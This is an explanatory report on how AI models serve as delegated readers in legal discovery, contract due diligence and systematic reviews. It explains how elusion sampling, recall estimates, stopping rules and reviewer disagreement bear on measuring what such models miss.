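# AI as a Delegated Reader in Legal Discovery, Contract Review and Systematic Reviews

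## Three kinds of reading now handed to AI

Delegated reading means having an AI model read material that no person will read in full, then acting on the labels, extracts or summaries it produces. Litigators use models to sort the documents their clients must hand over in a lawsuit. Deal lawyers use them to review the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. Researchers who write systematic reviews, which gather and combine the studies on a question, use them to pick relevant studies out of thousands of search results.

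Litigators and review authors were delegating reading to earlier kinds of machine learning before ChatGPT, and much of the vocabulary for describing a machine reader's mistakes comes from that period.

### Discovery

Discovery, which English courts call disclosure, is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must find and hand over relevant documents. A document is responsive if it falls within the other side's request. The party that holds a responsive document must produce it unless it is privileged, which broadly means that the law protects it as a confidential exchange between lawyer and client.

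*Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust class action in a federal court in California, shows the process unusually clearly because the parties fought over it. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* (2026) recounts the plan that LinkedIn disclosed in May 2026. LinkedIn started with the files of 19 custodians, the people whose records were open to search. Two of them held about 800 gigabytes. LinkedIn then applied 25 search strings, which left 204,444 documents. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that only the documents caught by those strings went on to the model.

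Relativity aiR, a review tool built on OpenAI models, would then make the final decision on whether each document was responsive. It gives a recommendation for every document, with citations to the text and a written rationale. People would check samples from each category. Privilege review and production normally follow, although the court's order does not describe them.

This process can miss a relevant document at several points. If the search strings don't match the document, the model never receives it, and sampling from the model's categories won't find it. The model may also mislabel the document, or the software may be unable to read it. Quinn Emanuel's *The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (2026) lists image files, Excel files and audio among the formats that may need a separate workflow.

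The same law firm describes how the software has changed. Technology-assisted review (TAR) is document review in which software ranks or labels the documents. In the first version, a person coded a sample, called the seed set, and the software extended those decisions to the remaining documents. Later versions use active learning, in which the software keeps retraining on reviewers' latest decisions and moves the documents it scores as most likely to be responsive to the front of the queue. Generative AI review, the kind LinkedIn chose, needs no training set. A lawyer writes instructions much like those a team of human reviewers would get, and a large language model applies them to each document. Quinn Emanuel advises testing and revising the instructions before the full run because the model does not improve during it. DLA Piper (2026) noted that the court in *Schulte* treated the new tool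 no differently from older TAR.

The other side and the court both rely on this reading. A missed document might have proved a claim, and the party that needed it may never learn that it exists. The producing side has a stake too, since its lawyers must certify under Rule 26(g) of the federal rules that they made a reasonable inquiry.

Opponents therefore have good reason to look for errors, but they lack access to the information they need to find them. The *Schulte* plaintiffs asked for error rates, the number of human reviewers and an estimate of how many responsive documents the review had wrongly set aside. The judge refused because they had not identified a specific gap in the production. ComplexDiscovery points out that only the producing party has the data needed to estimate how many responsive documents were wrongly set aside.

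### Due diligence on contracts

Before buying a company, a buyer has its lawyers examine the target's contracts, permits, loans and disputes. The seller puts the documents in a virtual data room, often in folders that give little indication of which documents are legally important, and the lawyers work through them against a deadline.

*From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXI, a system that covers the whole process. The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS is still developing it with the law firm GÖRG. LEXI first converts each file to text and records where every passage sits on the page. A language model then sorts the documents into 72 types, from areas such as employment, financing and real estate. When several types are plausible, a lawyer chooses among them.

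Each document type has its own list of questions, such as which country's law governs the contract. For each question, the model returns an answer, an explanation and one or more word-for-word quotations with page numbers. It also marks the answer as copied from the text, inferred from it, or not found. Lawyers then correct the answers, add recommendations and assign a risk rating. Only reviewed findings go into the draft report for the client, which the lawyers edit again before sending.

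This careful design keeps legal judgment with the lawyers, but information can disappear unnoticed in two places. If a document gets the wrong type and nobody corrects it, the model answers the wrong list of questions. If the reviewed record contains nothing on a topic, that topic stays empty in the report, whether the data room held nothing on it or the model missed it. Hübers and colleagues have so far tested the sorting on 149 documents and the extraction on 41 answers, but have not yet formally evaluated the report stage. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and smaller versions of it, which newer models have since surpassed.

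The buyer relies on the report when deciding whether to go ahead, at what price and on what terms. Ideals' *How dealmakers are using AI to gain an edge in M&A* describes an energy deal that fell through the day before closing because the building site had no road access for trucks, which due diligence had missed. The story comes from the head of a company that sells a diligence tool, so it is best treated as an illustration. The buyer was also fairly lucky to find out while it could still walk away. After closing, the buyer usually bears the consequences of an overlooked termination right or missing consent.

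If the buyer's lawyers miss an unfavourable clause, few outsiders will catch it in time. The seller knows the documents but has little reason to point it out. The buyer's team therefore has to find its own errors, under the same deadline that led it to delegate the reading.

### Systematic reviews

A systematic review tries to find all the research on a defined question and combine the findings. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (Scotti, Young and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual steps. The team writes a protocol and searches several databases. At least two people then independently screen the search results, deciding which studies belong in the review first from the title and abstract and then from the full text. At least two people also assess each included study for bias and extract its data by copying specified facts and figures, such as the number of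 patients in each group, into a structured record. The team then summarises the data or pools them statistically.

Scotti and colleagues examined 2,271 published reviews and found an average screening load of 5,772 records per review, with very wide variation.

At the screening stage, software can put the records most likely to be relevant first, usually by active learning, or it can exclude records outright. If the team still reads every record, a better order saves some time but delegates none of the reading. The team delegates reading once it stops partway down the ranked list or lets the software reject records that nobody will look at. Large language models can also screen from written criteria, and teams have begun to try them on data extraction.

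Doctors, guideline panels and policymakers rely on systematic reviews, mostly without going back to the underlying studies. The effect of missing a study is hard to predict. Leaving out one small trial among forty may change nothing, while leaving out the only large one could reverse the conclusion. Flemyng (2025), in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, surveyed 92 people with an interest in the field and found support for AI so long as its errors do not affect a review's findings. That standard is sensible but difficult to apply, because a team cannot tell whether a missing study would have mattered until it has found the study.

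Outsiders can check a systematic review more easily than they can check document review in a lawsuit, because most of the literature is open to anyone with library access and a published search can be run again. Researchers whose trial was left out have an obvious motive to complain. But hardly anyone else has a reason to screen several thousand abstracts a second time, so little of this checking happens.

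### How to describe a reader's mistakes

The table below illustrates a few measures that later sections use, with invented numbers for two collections of 100,000 documents.

| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Richness | 10% | 1% |
| Documents the model marks relevant | 12,000 | 800 |
| Of those, really relevant | 9,000 | 500 |
| Precision | 75% | 62.5% |
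| Recall | 90% | 50% |
| Set-aside pile | 88,000 | 99,200 |
| Relevant documents in that pile | 1,000 | 500 |
| Elusion | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Richness is the share of the whole collection that is relevant. Recall, which systematic reviewers call sensitivity, is the share of all relevant items that the process found. Precision is the share of items marked relevant that are relevant. Items marked not relevant go into the set-aside pile, which lawyers call the null set. Normally nobody reads it. Elusion is the share of that pile that is relevant.

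Elusion can mislead when relevant documents are rare, because it will be low almost regardless of how well the model performs. The model in Collection B missed half of the relevant documents, yet its elusion was less than half that of Collection A. A lawyer who reported that only one set-aside document in 200 was relevant would sound reassuring.

All these figures also depend on a reference reader, the person whose judgments of relevance count as correct when others calculate recall and precision. Reference readers disagree with one another, even on simple matters. When members of Scotti and colleagues' team independently recorded which software 113 of the reviews had used, their agreement was about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is a good score, but the task was largely factual. Whether an email "relates to" a pricing decision is more open to argument,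 so a model that disagrees with the reference reader about such an email may be wrong or may have taken another reasonable view.

### Omission and fabrication

The two basic errors a delegated reader can make are fabrication (reporting something that is not in the text) and omission (leaving out something that is). Fabrication is much easier to catch.

A buyer might want to know which of the 300 leases in a data room let the landlord terminate if the tenant's ownership changes. If the model reports such a clause in a lease that has none, a lawyer can turn to the cited page and see that it is missing. LEXI automates part of this check. Separate software searches the document for each quotation the model produces, and a quotation it can't find gets no highlight on the page. A model can still quote a real sentence and draw the wrong conclusion from it, but the lawyer knows which sentence to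 check.

If the model returns "not found" for a lease that does contain the clause, the lawyer sees the same answer as for the leases that lack it, with no quotation or page reference to check. Someone has to read the lease to discover the mistake, and that reading is the work the team delegated to the model. Reading one lease is easy, but nothing in the output indicates which of the 300 to read.

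Omissions sometimes show up indirectly. In discovery, the other side may notice a reply to an email that was never produced, or unusually few files from a key employee. ComplexDiscovery recommends that requesting parties look for such gaps, because a court may otherwise refuse to order any disclosure about the review. But these clues depend on luck and on the missing item having left a trace elsewhere.

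Both errors occur in systematic reviews too. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*, a 2026 tutorial, notes reports of AI tools omitting outcomes and inventing numbers during data extraction, and warns that these errors may pass undetected into the pooled results. Even fabrications can survive here, because once a number has been extracted, people tend to work from the spreadsheet rather than the original paper.

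Professionals seem to worry mainly about fabrication. In a survey of the legal industry, Secretariat (2026) found that 46% of respondents named hallucinations as a barrier to adopting AI, second only to privacy. SS&C Intralinks' *AI in M&A Dealmaking*, based on a survey of 400 deal professionals in early 2026, reports that 40% had experienced hallucinated outputs that led, or nearly led, to inaccurate diligence. It gives no matching figure for omissions, and respondents could hardly have supplied a reliable one, since they would know only about the omissions that someone later found.

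How serious the difficulty is depends on what the model produces. A yes/no label carries very little information, and a reader can check it only by opening the document. But every document gets a label, and each label is either right or wrong by the reference reader's standard, so a team can estimate how much the model missed by reading a random sample of the documents it set aside. The written rationale that newer tools attach to each label helps people see why a mistake happened, but only after they have opened the document and found the mistake.

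Extracted facts are easier to check one at a time, particularly when they come with a quotation. Because the questions are fixed in advance, a missing answer shows up as a blank, and a team can sample the blanks as it would sample a set-aside pile. But anything nobody thought to ask about stays out of the record, which may have been the case with the road that trucks could not use.

Free-text summaries are the hardest of the three to check. A patient reader can detect fabrications by comparing each sentence with the source. Omissions are harder to detect because there is no agreed list of what the summary should contain. Two competent lawyers might leave out different things when summarising the same 90-page agreement, without either being clearly wrong. Nobody can calculate recall without first reading the source and listing what the summary should include.

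Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews in health care, has reproduced recommendations for review authors from Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE), guidance updated in March 2026. One RAISE category, "human verification required", typically means that a person reads all of the AI's output and corrects it. This suits a draft protocol but would do little for a list of selected studies, where the most important errors are studies wrongly left out. Another category permits use only if the team evaluates the tool's performance within the review itself, which can include checking a sample of the studies the tool rejected.

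### How widely each field uses AI

Most of the adoption figures for discovery come from the industry that sells and supports the software. The most specific are in eDiscovery Today's *The 2026 State of the Industry Report is out!* (2026), which reports on a survey of 559 people conducted between December 2025 and January 2026. It found that 17.7% use generative AI in all or most of their cases. For predictive coding, an older name for TAR, 34.4% use it in all or most cases and 26.9% in very few or none. *A Reflection on eDiscovery Today's 2026 State of the Industry Report* (Fong, 2026) adds from the same survey that 66.2% have applied generative AI to document review in actual projects. Many practitioners therefore seem to have tried the technology, while a minority use it routinely. These figures may overstate adoption, since more than a third of the respondents work for software or service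 providers.

Surveys that ask broader questions report higher use. Secretariat found that 91% of its respondents had used generative AI in the past year, which would include a lawyer who used it once to shorten a letter. Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) puts organisational use at 40% across legal, tax, risk and government work, up from 22% a year earlier. Among the legal professionals who use generative AI, 74% use it for document review, though that phrase can cover anything from a single contract to half a million emails. No court or official body appears to count how many productions rely on a model's labels.

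Figures for deal work vary even more. Estimates of how many dealmakers or their organisations use AI at any stage of a deal range from 45% (Bain's *M&A Report*, 2026) to 90% (Deloitte, 2026). Deloitte (2025) found that 86% of corporate and private equity leaders used generative AI in deals, but only 35% of those users applied it to due diligence. A few months later SS&C Intralinks, which sells data rooms, reported that 61% of its respondents used AI for document review during diligence and 49% for legal or compliance review. The two surveys had different samples, and SS&C Intralinks asked about AI in general rather than generative AI.

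The survey's breakdown by profession and rank is more informative than its headline figure. Only 39% of law firms described AI as fully integrated into most stages of their deals, against 69% of investment banks and advisory firms. More than two thirds of partners and senior executives described it that way, but only 29% of associates and analysts did. If junior staff still do most of the document reading, their estimate is probably more accurate. None of these surveys gives the share of contracts that a model read but no lawyer did, which would matter most here.

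There is better evidence on AI use in systematic reviews, because researchers can count what published reviews report. Scotti and colleagues examined reviews published from 2017 to 2024 in Cochrane's database, *Campbell Systematic Reviews* and *Environmental Evidence*. Only 121 of the 2,271 reviews, about 5%, explicitly reported using machine learning. Of those, 115 used it for screening and one for data extraction. The share reached 12.1% in 2024. Another 36.9% of that year's reviews used software with optional machine-learning features but did not make clear whether those features were switched on, so the true rate could be much higher.

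Organisations may also use AI more than the published record shows. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Improve Evidence Synthesis Production Efficiency* (2025) found that 27 of 39 commissioned reviews at a single institute used some form of AI or machine learning. Disclosure statements give little indication of who or what read the studies. *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews* (2026) examined 188 reviews that carried a statement about AI use, and in 92% of them the authors had used the tools for writing the manuscript.

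There is little evidence on how often reviews use large language models in particular. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* (2026) searched up to September 2025 and found 111 health reviews that reported using AI tools, mostly to screen titles and abstracts. Only eight had used OpenAI's models. No official body appears to publish a current count of reviews in which a language model did the screening or extraction. Cochrane is testing two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with its author teams, and planned to have results in the latter part of 2026.

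## How sampling measures errors in documents nobody has read

A team can have a person read a random sample of the documents a model set aside to estimate how much it missed. Lawyers call this an elusion test, and US judges have discussed it in cases such as *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018) and *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023). Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues cite both rulings in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026) and treat generative AI as a new tool subject to the same checks.

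Much of the research on checking legal reviews comes from Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, at the University of Waterloo. They developed and trademarked a version of active learning, so they have a commercial interest in some of the comparisons below.

### A worked example

The calculation uses three formulas:

- Precision = responsive documents found ÷ documents marked responsive
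- Elusion = responsive documents missed ÷ documents set aside
- Recall = responsive documents found ÷ (responsive documents found + responsive documents missed)

Suppose a model marks 16,000 of 200,000 documents as responsive and sets aside the other 184,000. A lawyer reads a random sample of the 16,000 and agrees with the model on 75% of the sample, so the model has found about 12,000 responsive documents.

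The lawyer then reads 1,500 random documents from the set-aside pile and finds 6 that are responsive. That is an elusion of 0.4%, and 0.4% of 184,000 is 736 missed documents. Recall is therefore 12,000 ÷ 12,736, or about 94%.

The recall estimate is uncertain because it depends on the 6 responsive documents found in the sample. Another random sample of the same pile might easily have contained 3, or 10. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. For 6 hits in 1,500, the interval runs from about 0.15% to 0.87%, or roughly 270 to 1,600 missed documents. With precision held at 75%, recall could range from 88% to 98%.

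Nearly all the uncertainty in the recall estimate comes from the handful of relevant documents found in the set-aside pile. Precision is uncertain too, but it adds little. If the lawyer sampled 400 of the marked documents, the estimated number of relevant documents among all those marked would lie between about 11,300 and 12,700, which changes the recall estimate by less than half a percentage point in either direction.

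### Why a low elusion rate can hide a poor review

In a second example, the collection has far fewer responsive documents. The model marks 400 and is right about 300 of them, so precision is again 75%. It again sets aside 184,000 documents, and the lawyer again finds 6 responsive ones in a sample of 1,500 of them.

| | Low end of interval | Estimate | High end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elusion | 0.15% | 0.4% | 0.87% |
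| Documents missed | 270 | 736 | 1,600 |
| Recall if the model found 12,000 | 98% | 94% | 88% |
| Recall if the model found 300 | 53% | 29% | 16% |

The same test result therefore means little unless the team also reports how many responsive documents it found.

Even a good recall figure offers little protection against losing one particular document. If a single email in the set-aside pile would decide the case, a sample of 1,500 from the pile's 184,000 documents has about a 0.8% chance of including it. With ten such emails, the chance of finding at least one is only about 8%. To have a 95% chance of finding the single email, the team would have to read 95% of the pile, which defeats the purpose of delegating the reading.

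Lawyers often ask for a sample with "a 2% margin of error at 95% confidence", which requires about 2,400 documents. This description makes the sample sound more exact than it is. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, explain that the 2% is a share of the whole population, not of the rare thing being counted. In their example, 2% of 2,400 surveyed Canadians believe the earth is flat. Two percent of 38 million Canadians is 760,000 people, so the survey gives an estimate of 760,000 flat-earthers with a margin of error of plus or minus 760,000.

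In the worked example, 2% of the set-aside pile is 3,680 documents, five times the estimated number missed. The true interval is narrower because hits are rare, but it is still far wider than two points of recall. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, conclude that samples of this size may expose a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

### What it means to find nothing

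If the lawyer reads the whole sample and finds no responsive documents, the pile may still contain some. The sample only sets an upper limit on how many there could be.

If a share *p* of the pile is responsive, the chance that *n* random documents are all non-responsive is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3 ÷ *n*. So a team that finds no responsive documents in a random sample of *n* can be 95% confident that *p* is no higher than 3 ÷ *n*, a result known as the rule of three.

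If a sample of 1,500 contains no responsive documents, the ceiling on the share of responsive documents in the pile is 0.2%, or 368 in a pile of 184,000. Recall is then at least 97% if the model found 12,000 responsive documents, but could be as low as 45% if it found 300.

For zero hits in 1,600 documents, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.19%, while Grossman and Cormack give 0.23% in their 2020 chapter. They use a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end. Either convention is acceptable if the team says which it used.

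The chapter also shows that the upper limit can be far above the true number. About 617 Canadians receive a cancer diagnosis on an average day. A survey of 2,400 people on one day would probably find none of them, and the upper limit would then be 57,000, more than ninety times the real number. Reading twice as many documents without finding an error only halves the upper limit.

### Deciding when to stop

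In active learning, reviewers work down a ranked list in which relevant documents become steadily rarer, and somebody has to decide when to stop. People are bad at judging this by feel. In a 1985 study, David Blair and M. E. Maron asked lawyers and paralegals to search a collection about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average, they had found 20%.

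Review teams use rules to decide when to stop. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, stopped when fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, recommend a simpler rule, which is to stop once the documents coded non-relevant outnumber the relevant ones by more than 1,000. Early in a good review most documents are relevant, so the difference stays far below 1,000. It passes 1,000 only after relevant documents have become scarce.

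Reviewers using the "knee method" decide when to stop by plotting relevant documents found against documents read. The line climbs steeply and then flattens, and they stop well past the bend, or "knee". *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) cites evidence that the method reaches recall above 90% more than 95% of the time, though with precision well below 50%. That evidence rests on the assumption that reviewers never make mistakes, and a document counted as found once the software had shown it to the reviewer, even if the reviewer then rejected it.

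Screening for systematic reviews poses the same problem, but rules designed for lawsuits do not work as well there. A batch of 200 in which fewer than 5% of records are relevant can still contain nine relevant ones. A review with 25 relevant studies could satisfy O'Halloran's rule in its first 600 records while still finding eight of them in every batch. The "1,000 more" rule is safer here. With 50 relevant studies, it would end screening after about 1,100 records, roughly a fifth of the average screening load that Scotti and colleagues found.

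A simple alternative is to stop after a long run of irrelevant records. If 1% of the remaining records were relevant and they came in random order, a run of 100 irrelevant ones would still happen 37% of the time. It takes a run of about 300 to bring that chance down to 5%, which is the rule of three again. In practice the software puts the records most likely to be relevant first, so if the ranking works, a long run of irrelevant ones is better evidence that few relevant records remain than this calculation suggests. But the software may rank a relevant study near the bottom because it uses unusual vocabulary or has no abstract, and stopping early would then miss it. Reviewers can check for such studies by reading a random sample of the unread records, although with so few relevant studies left, the sample will usually contain none.

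If a team dislikes a sample's result, reviews a little more and samples again, it gets another chance to pass by luck. If each sample has a 30% chance of passing by luck, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three will pass. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the team decided in advance to take one sample and accept the result.

Generative AI review has no such stopping point, since the model labels everything in one run. The team decides which labels count as responsive. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, identify only two workable cut-offs in Relativity aiR, a strict one and a liberal one that also includes documents the tool labels marginal. They see no principled way to choose between them. With older TAR tools, a team can set the cut-off anywhere in the ranking.

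### Why the person checking must not know the model's answer

These calculations depend on the person who reads the sample. If that person knows the documents come from the set-aside pile, they know that a good review should have left nothing responsive in it. They may also have done the original review. Every responsive document they find lowers the recall figure and may mean more weeks of review.

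Grossman and Cormack's 2021 article compares such reviewers to Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic. Investigators found that he could answer only when the questioner knew the answer, because he was picking up unconscious cues. An honest reviewer can do something similar. Many documents are borderline, and a slight shift in attitude is enough to get most of them classified the way that suits the reviewer.

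The best evidence of how much this matters comes from a lawsuit over the collapse of an Irish insurance company, with about $1 billion at stake. O'Halloran and colleagues had ten barristers review 169,000 documents in response to ten broad requests, using two active-learning tools, Grossman and Cormack's and a leading commercial one. The researchers then estimated the commercial tool's recall in different ways.

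In the elusion tests, the original reviewers read a sample of the unread documents, and other reviewers then read the same sample. For the blind test, the researchers sampled every pile, including documents that reviewers had already coded as relevant or not relevant. An independent reviewer judged the combined sample without knowing the earlier decisions. The case settled before the researchers finished the blind test for every request, but they have figures for six.

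| Request | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, other reviewers | Blind sample of all piles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

For five of the six requests, the original reviewers' elusion test estimated recall 16 to 36 points higher than the blind test did. For request 4, its estimate was 14 points lower. Using different reviewers did not reliably help, and on request 7 it made the overestimate much worse.

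There are two reasons to treat these figures with some caution. First, *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, covers the same project but reports blind recall of 73% for request 1 and 88% for request 3, which nearly eliminates the gap for request 3. Second, two of the researchers had developed the competing tool. Both papers still show the general pattern, though, and Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a larger gap in a 2026 test by the law firm Redgrave. The standard check there estimated an active-learning review's recall at 100%, while a random sample of the whole collection put it at 64%.

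An ordinary elusion test, which samples the unread documents, assumes that human reviewers correctly coded every document they read. The count of documents found is too high if they wrongly coded some as responsive, and the test can't reveal responsive documents they wrongly rejected, because those are not in the unread pile. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives the example of a collection in which reviewers coded 250,000 documents responsive and 750,000 non-responsive and left 4 million unread. If they were wrong about 4% of the 750,000, they missed 30,000 responsive documents that an elusion test would never find.

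The worked example partly avoids this problem because the lawyer sampled both of the model's piles, and no human had rejected any documents. If people later read the 16,000 marked documents and withhold some as non-responsive, the problem returns.

A sound check therefore samples every pile where a responsive document could have ended up. Under the model protocol in Grossman and Cormack's 2020 chapter, the team samples 400 documents marked responsive, 400 that human reviewers rejected, 1,600 that the software excluded and, if the team used search terms, 1,600 that the terms excluded. The team shuffles them together, and a lawyer who knows the case judges each one without seeing which pile it came from, how anyone coded it or what score the software gave it. To estimate recall, the team multiplies the share of responsive documents in each sample by the size of the pile it came from and adds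 up the results.

Search terms can make a large difference to this total. Suppose the 200,000 documents in the worked example remained after search terms had removed a million others. If a sample of 1,600 from that million contains just 2 responsive documents, the search terms removed about 1,250 responsive documents, considerably more than the model missed. Counting these documents lowers recall for the whole process from 94% to 86%.

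The recall of a production depends on every stage of the review, not only the model, because the recall rates of successive stages multiply. Grossman and Cormack's 2021 article gives the example of search terms with 70% recall, followed by software with 80% and human reviewers with 75%, which together find only 42% of the relevant documents. This calculation is exact if the team measures each stage on the documents that reached it. If the team measures the stages separately and the same obvious documents tend to pass all of them, multiplying the figures understates total recall.

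### Why competent readers disagree

Even a blind and conscientious reader is only one reader. Two lawyers with the same instructions will mark noticeably different sets of documents, and researchers usually measure this with overlap, also called the Jaccard index:

Overlap = documents both readers mark relevant ÷ documents at least one of them marks relevant

An overlap of 1 means the readers chose identical sets, and 0 means the sets had no documents in common. In their 2018 chapter, Grossman and Cormack say that if two reviewers each mark 100 documents, they will probably have no more than about 67 in common. If they share 67, they have marked 133 different documents between them, so the overlap is about 0.5.

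Overlap is more informative than the percentage of documents on which two reviewers agree, because most documents in most collections are plainly irrelevant. If two reviewers each mark 10 documents out of 1,000 as relevant and have none in common, they still agree on 98% of the collection.

Cormack and Grossman's 2026 paper collects several published figures. The last column below converts each figure into the number of documents two readers would both mark if each marked 100.

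| Who judged | Overlap | Shared documents out of 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| Two review teams against the original reviewers, in a US merger investigation | 0.158 and 0.163 | 27 and 28 |
| Retired intelligence analysts, in two pairings | 0.295 and 0.350 | 46 and 52 |
| One state archivist judging twice, on three questions | 0.602, 0.642 and 0.806 | 75, 78 and 89 |

The archivist, Roger Christman, had reviewed 401,960 emails from the office of a former governor of Virginia. More than two years later, he judged 2,798 of them again without seeing his earlier decisions. Although he knew the material better than almost anyone, he contradicted himself on 901 emails, and then judged those a third time to settle the matter. The researchers had drawn separate samples from different groups of emails, so 901 in 2,798 isn't his error rate for the whole collection.

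Some disagreement comes from vague requests, but the Irish project shows that it also develops during the review. Harbison and colleagues assigned barristers to pairs or groups of four, briefed each group together and gave its members some of the same documents to compare their decisions. Members agreed on 56% to 97% of these shared documents, depending on the request. By batch 35, one reviewer in a group of four was marking only 3% of documents relevant, while a colleague working from the same ranking was still marking 100% and did not fall to 10% until batch 52. The researchers concluded that reviewers sometimes form their own idea of relevance as they work, often by focusing on particular words, even with the written criteria in front of them.

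This also affects stopping rules. Any rule based on how many relevant documents are still turning up will end the review at different points for strict and generous readers.

Some of the disagreements were large. The researchers replaced yes/no coding with four grades for three of the requests, and on one of these, paired barristers were at least two grades apart on a fifth of the documents. More senior solicitors who knew the case well disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other.

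Even an excellent review will therefore score well below 100% recall against an independent reader. In 2000, the information scientist Ellen Voorhees estimated a practical upper limit of about 65% recall and 65% precision, based on how well two people agree. A process can raise recall by marking more documents as relevant, but this lowers precision, so scoring much higher on both is hard. O'Halloran and colleagues consider recall of 75% or more reasonably high and advise being wary of anyone who reports close to 100%.

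The worked example, with 94% recall and 75% precision, should raise the same suspicion, though there could be an innocent explanation. If the lawyer who judged the sample also wrote the model's instructions, both the judgments and the instructions would reflect an understanding of relevance that a stranger would not share. The high score would then show that the model followed its instructions, but not that another competent lawyer would accept the result.

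Disagreement matters less when the aim is to compare two processes. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports that two additional people rejudged every topic in a standard collection for testing search engines. They agreed poorly with the official judgments, but the ranking of the systems stayed stable. A strict reader lowers every system's precision and a generous one lowers every system's recall, so the better system usually still scores higher.

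### Comparing a process with full human review

Nobody can establish the true recall of a review, so *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compares its measured recall with the recall people would have achieved by reading every document, judging both by the same standard.

Grossman and Cormack had outlined a version of this comparison in their 2020 chapter, at which point they knew of no one who had used it:

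1. The team draws random samples from every pile, including the documents that search terms or software excluded, and shuffles them together.
2. Two equally qualified groups of reviewers judge the shuffled documents independently, without knowing the earlier labels.
3. One group's decisions become the reference. The other group serves as a control, standing in for people who read the whole collection.
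4. The team calculates recall and precision for both the real review and the control against the reference, giving each pile its proper weight.

If the real review does as well as the control, it is about as good as exhaustive human review would have been. The 2024 paper presents two strategies for building blind judgments into the review process and illustrates them with the Irish insurance case. These strategies are meant to avoid a circularity common in litigation, where the same reviewers' decisions train the software, determine when it stops and are then used to test whether it worked.

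Suppose the reference group finds 100 responsive documents, of which the control group marked 68 and the real review marked 72. The review's 72% recall looks like ordinary competent work next to the control's 68%, although an opponent could say that the review missed more than a quarter of the evidence. With only 100 responsive documents, each percentage has a margin of error of about nine points, so the four-point difference could be due to chance. Showing that one process is slightly better would take a much larger sample.

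A careless control group makes any process look good, and paying a second team to read several thousand documents is hard to justify in a small case. Matching human reviewers may also be a low bar, since their average recall was between 50% and 60% in the studies that Grossman and Cormack cite. It is a reasonable legal argument because courts have long accepted manual review, but it may not be enough for a patient whose treatment depends on a complete systematic review.

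### What the statistics take for granted

Recall gives every document the same weight. If a company has forty copies of a routine sales report and one email admitting to price-fixing, a review that finds the reports and misses the email has recall of 98%. Grossman and Cormack's 2020 chapter suggests that 70% or more of the responsive documents in a typical case are similar to one another and perhaps only marginally important, while a small, varied minority can matter a great deal. It recommends examining each missed document in the sample to see whether it belongs to a type that the review overlooked, and running targeted searches through the set-aside pile for the kinds of document that would be most harmful to miss. Auditors similarly pick out the riskiest transactions to inspect. In a systematic review, the equivalent would be searching the rejected records for large trials.

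The formulas also require a yes or no for every document, which Grossman and Cormack call a "convenient fiction" in their 2021 article. The fiction is harder to maintain when the question is vague. One of the Irish requests was so ambiguous that reviewers could justify rejecting almost everything in the elusion sample, so the commercial tool scored 98% recall with the original reviewers and 100% with the others. Free-text summaries fit the formulas worst because they have no fixed list of items to count.

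Finally, every document in the pile must have had the same chance of entering the sample, or a known chance that the team corrects for. Teams can easily break this condition by leaving out files that won't open, or by sampling only emails because they are quicker to read. Even a fair sample describes the pile as a whole and may hide a failure confined to one part. Suppose spreadsheets make up 1% of the 184,000 set-aside documents, and the model has missed all 368 responsive ones but nothing else. A sample of 1,500 would contain about 15 spreadsheets, of which perhaps 3 would be responsive. Estimated recall would be around 97%, although the model had found none of the responsive spreadsheets. A team that suspects such a weakness can take a separate sample of that file type. It also needs a new sample if the client adds more custodians or the vendor changes the model partway through, because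 the old sample came from a different pile.

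## Head-to-head tests of AI and lawyers in document review

Judging whether a model reads well enough requires a comparison with lawyers, who have tended to overestimate how well they do. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) had two defence lawyers search just under 40,000 documents as they would for a lawsuit. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, described the underlying case as a $237 million dispute over cost overruns and missed deadlines in building BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, although some accounts call it a train-accident case.

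The lawyers wrote 51 requests and said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents for each. Two paralegals turned the requests into keyword searches on an IBM system called STAIRS. The lawyers read the results and asked for further searches until they confirmed in writing that they were satisfied. The researchers then sampled the documents that the searches had not returned, concentrating on the parts of the collection most likely to contain relevant ones. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from.

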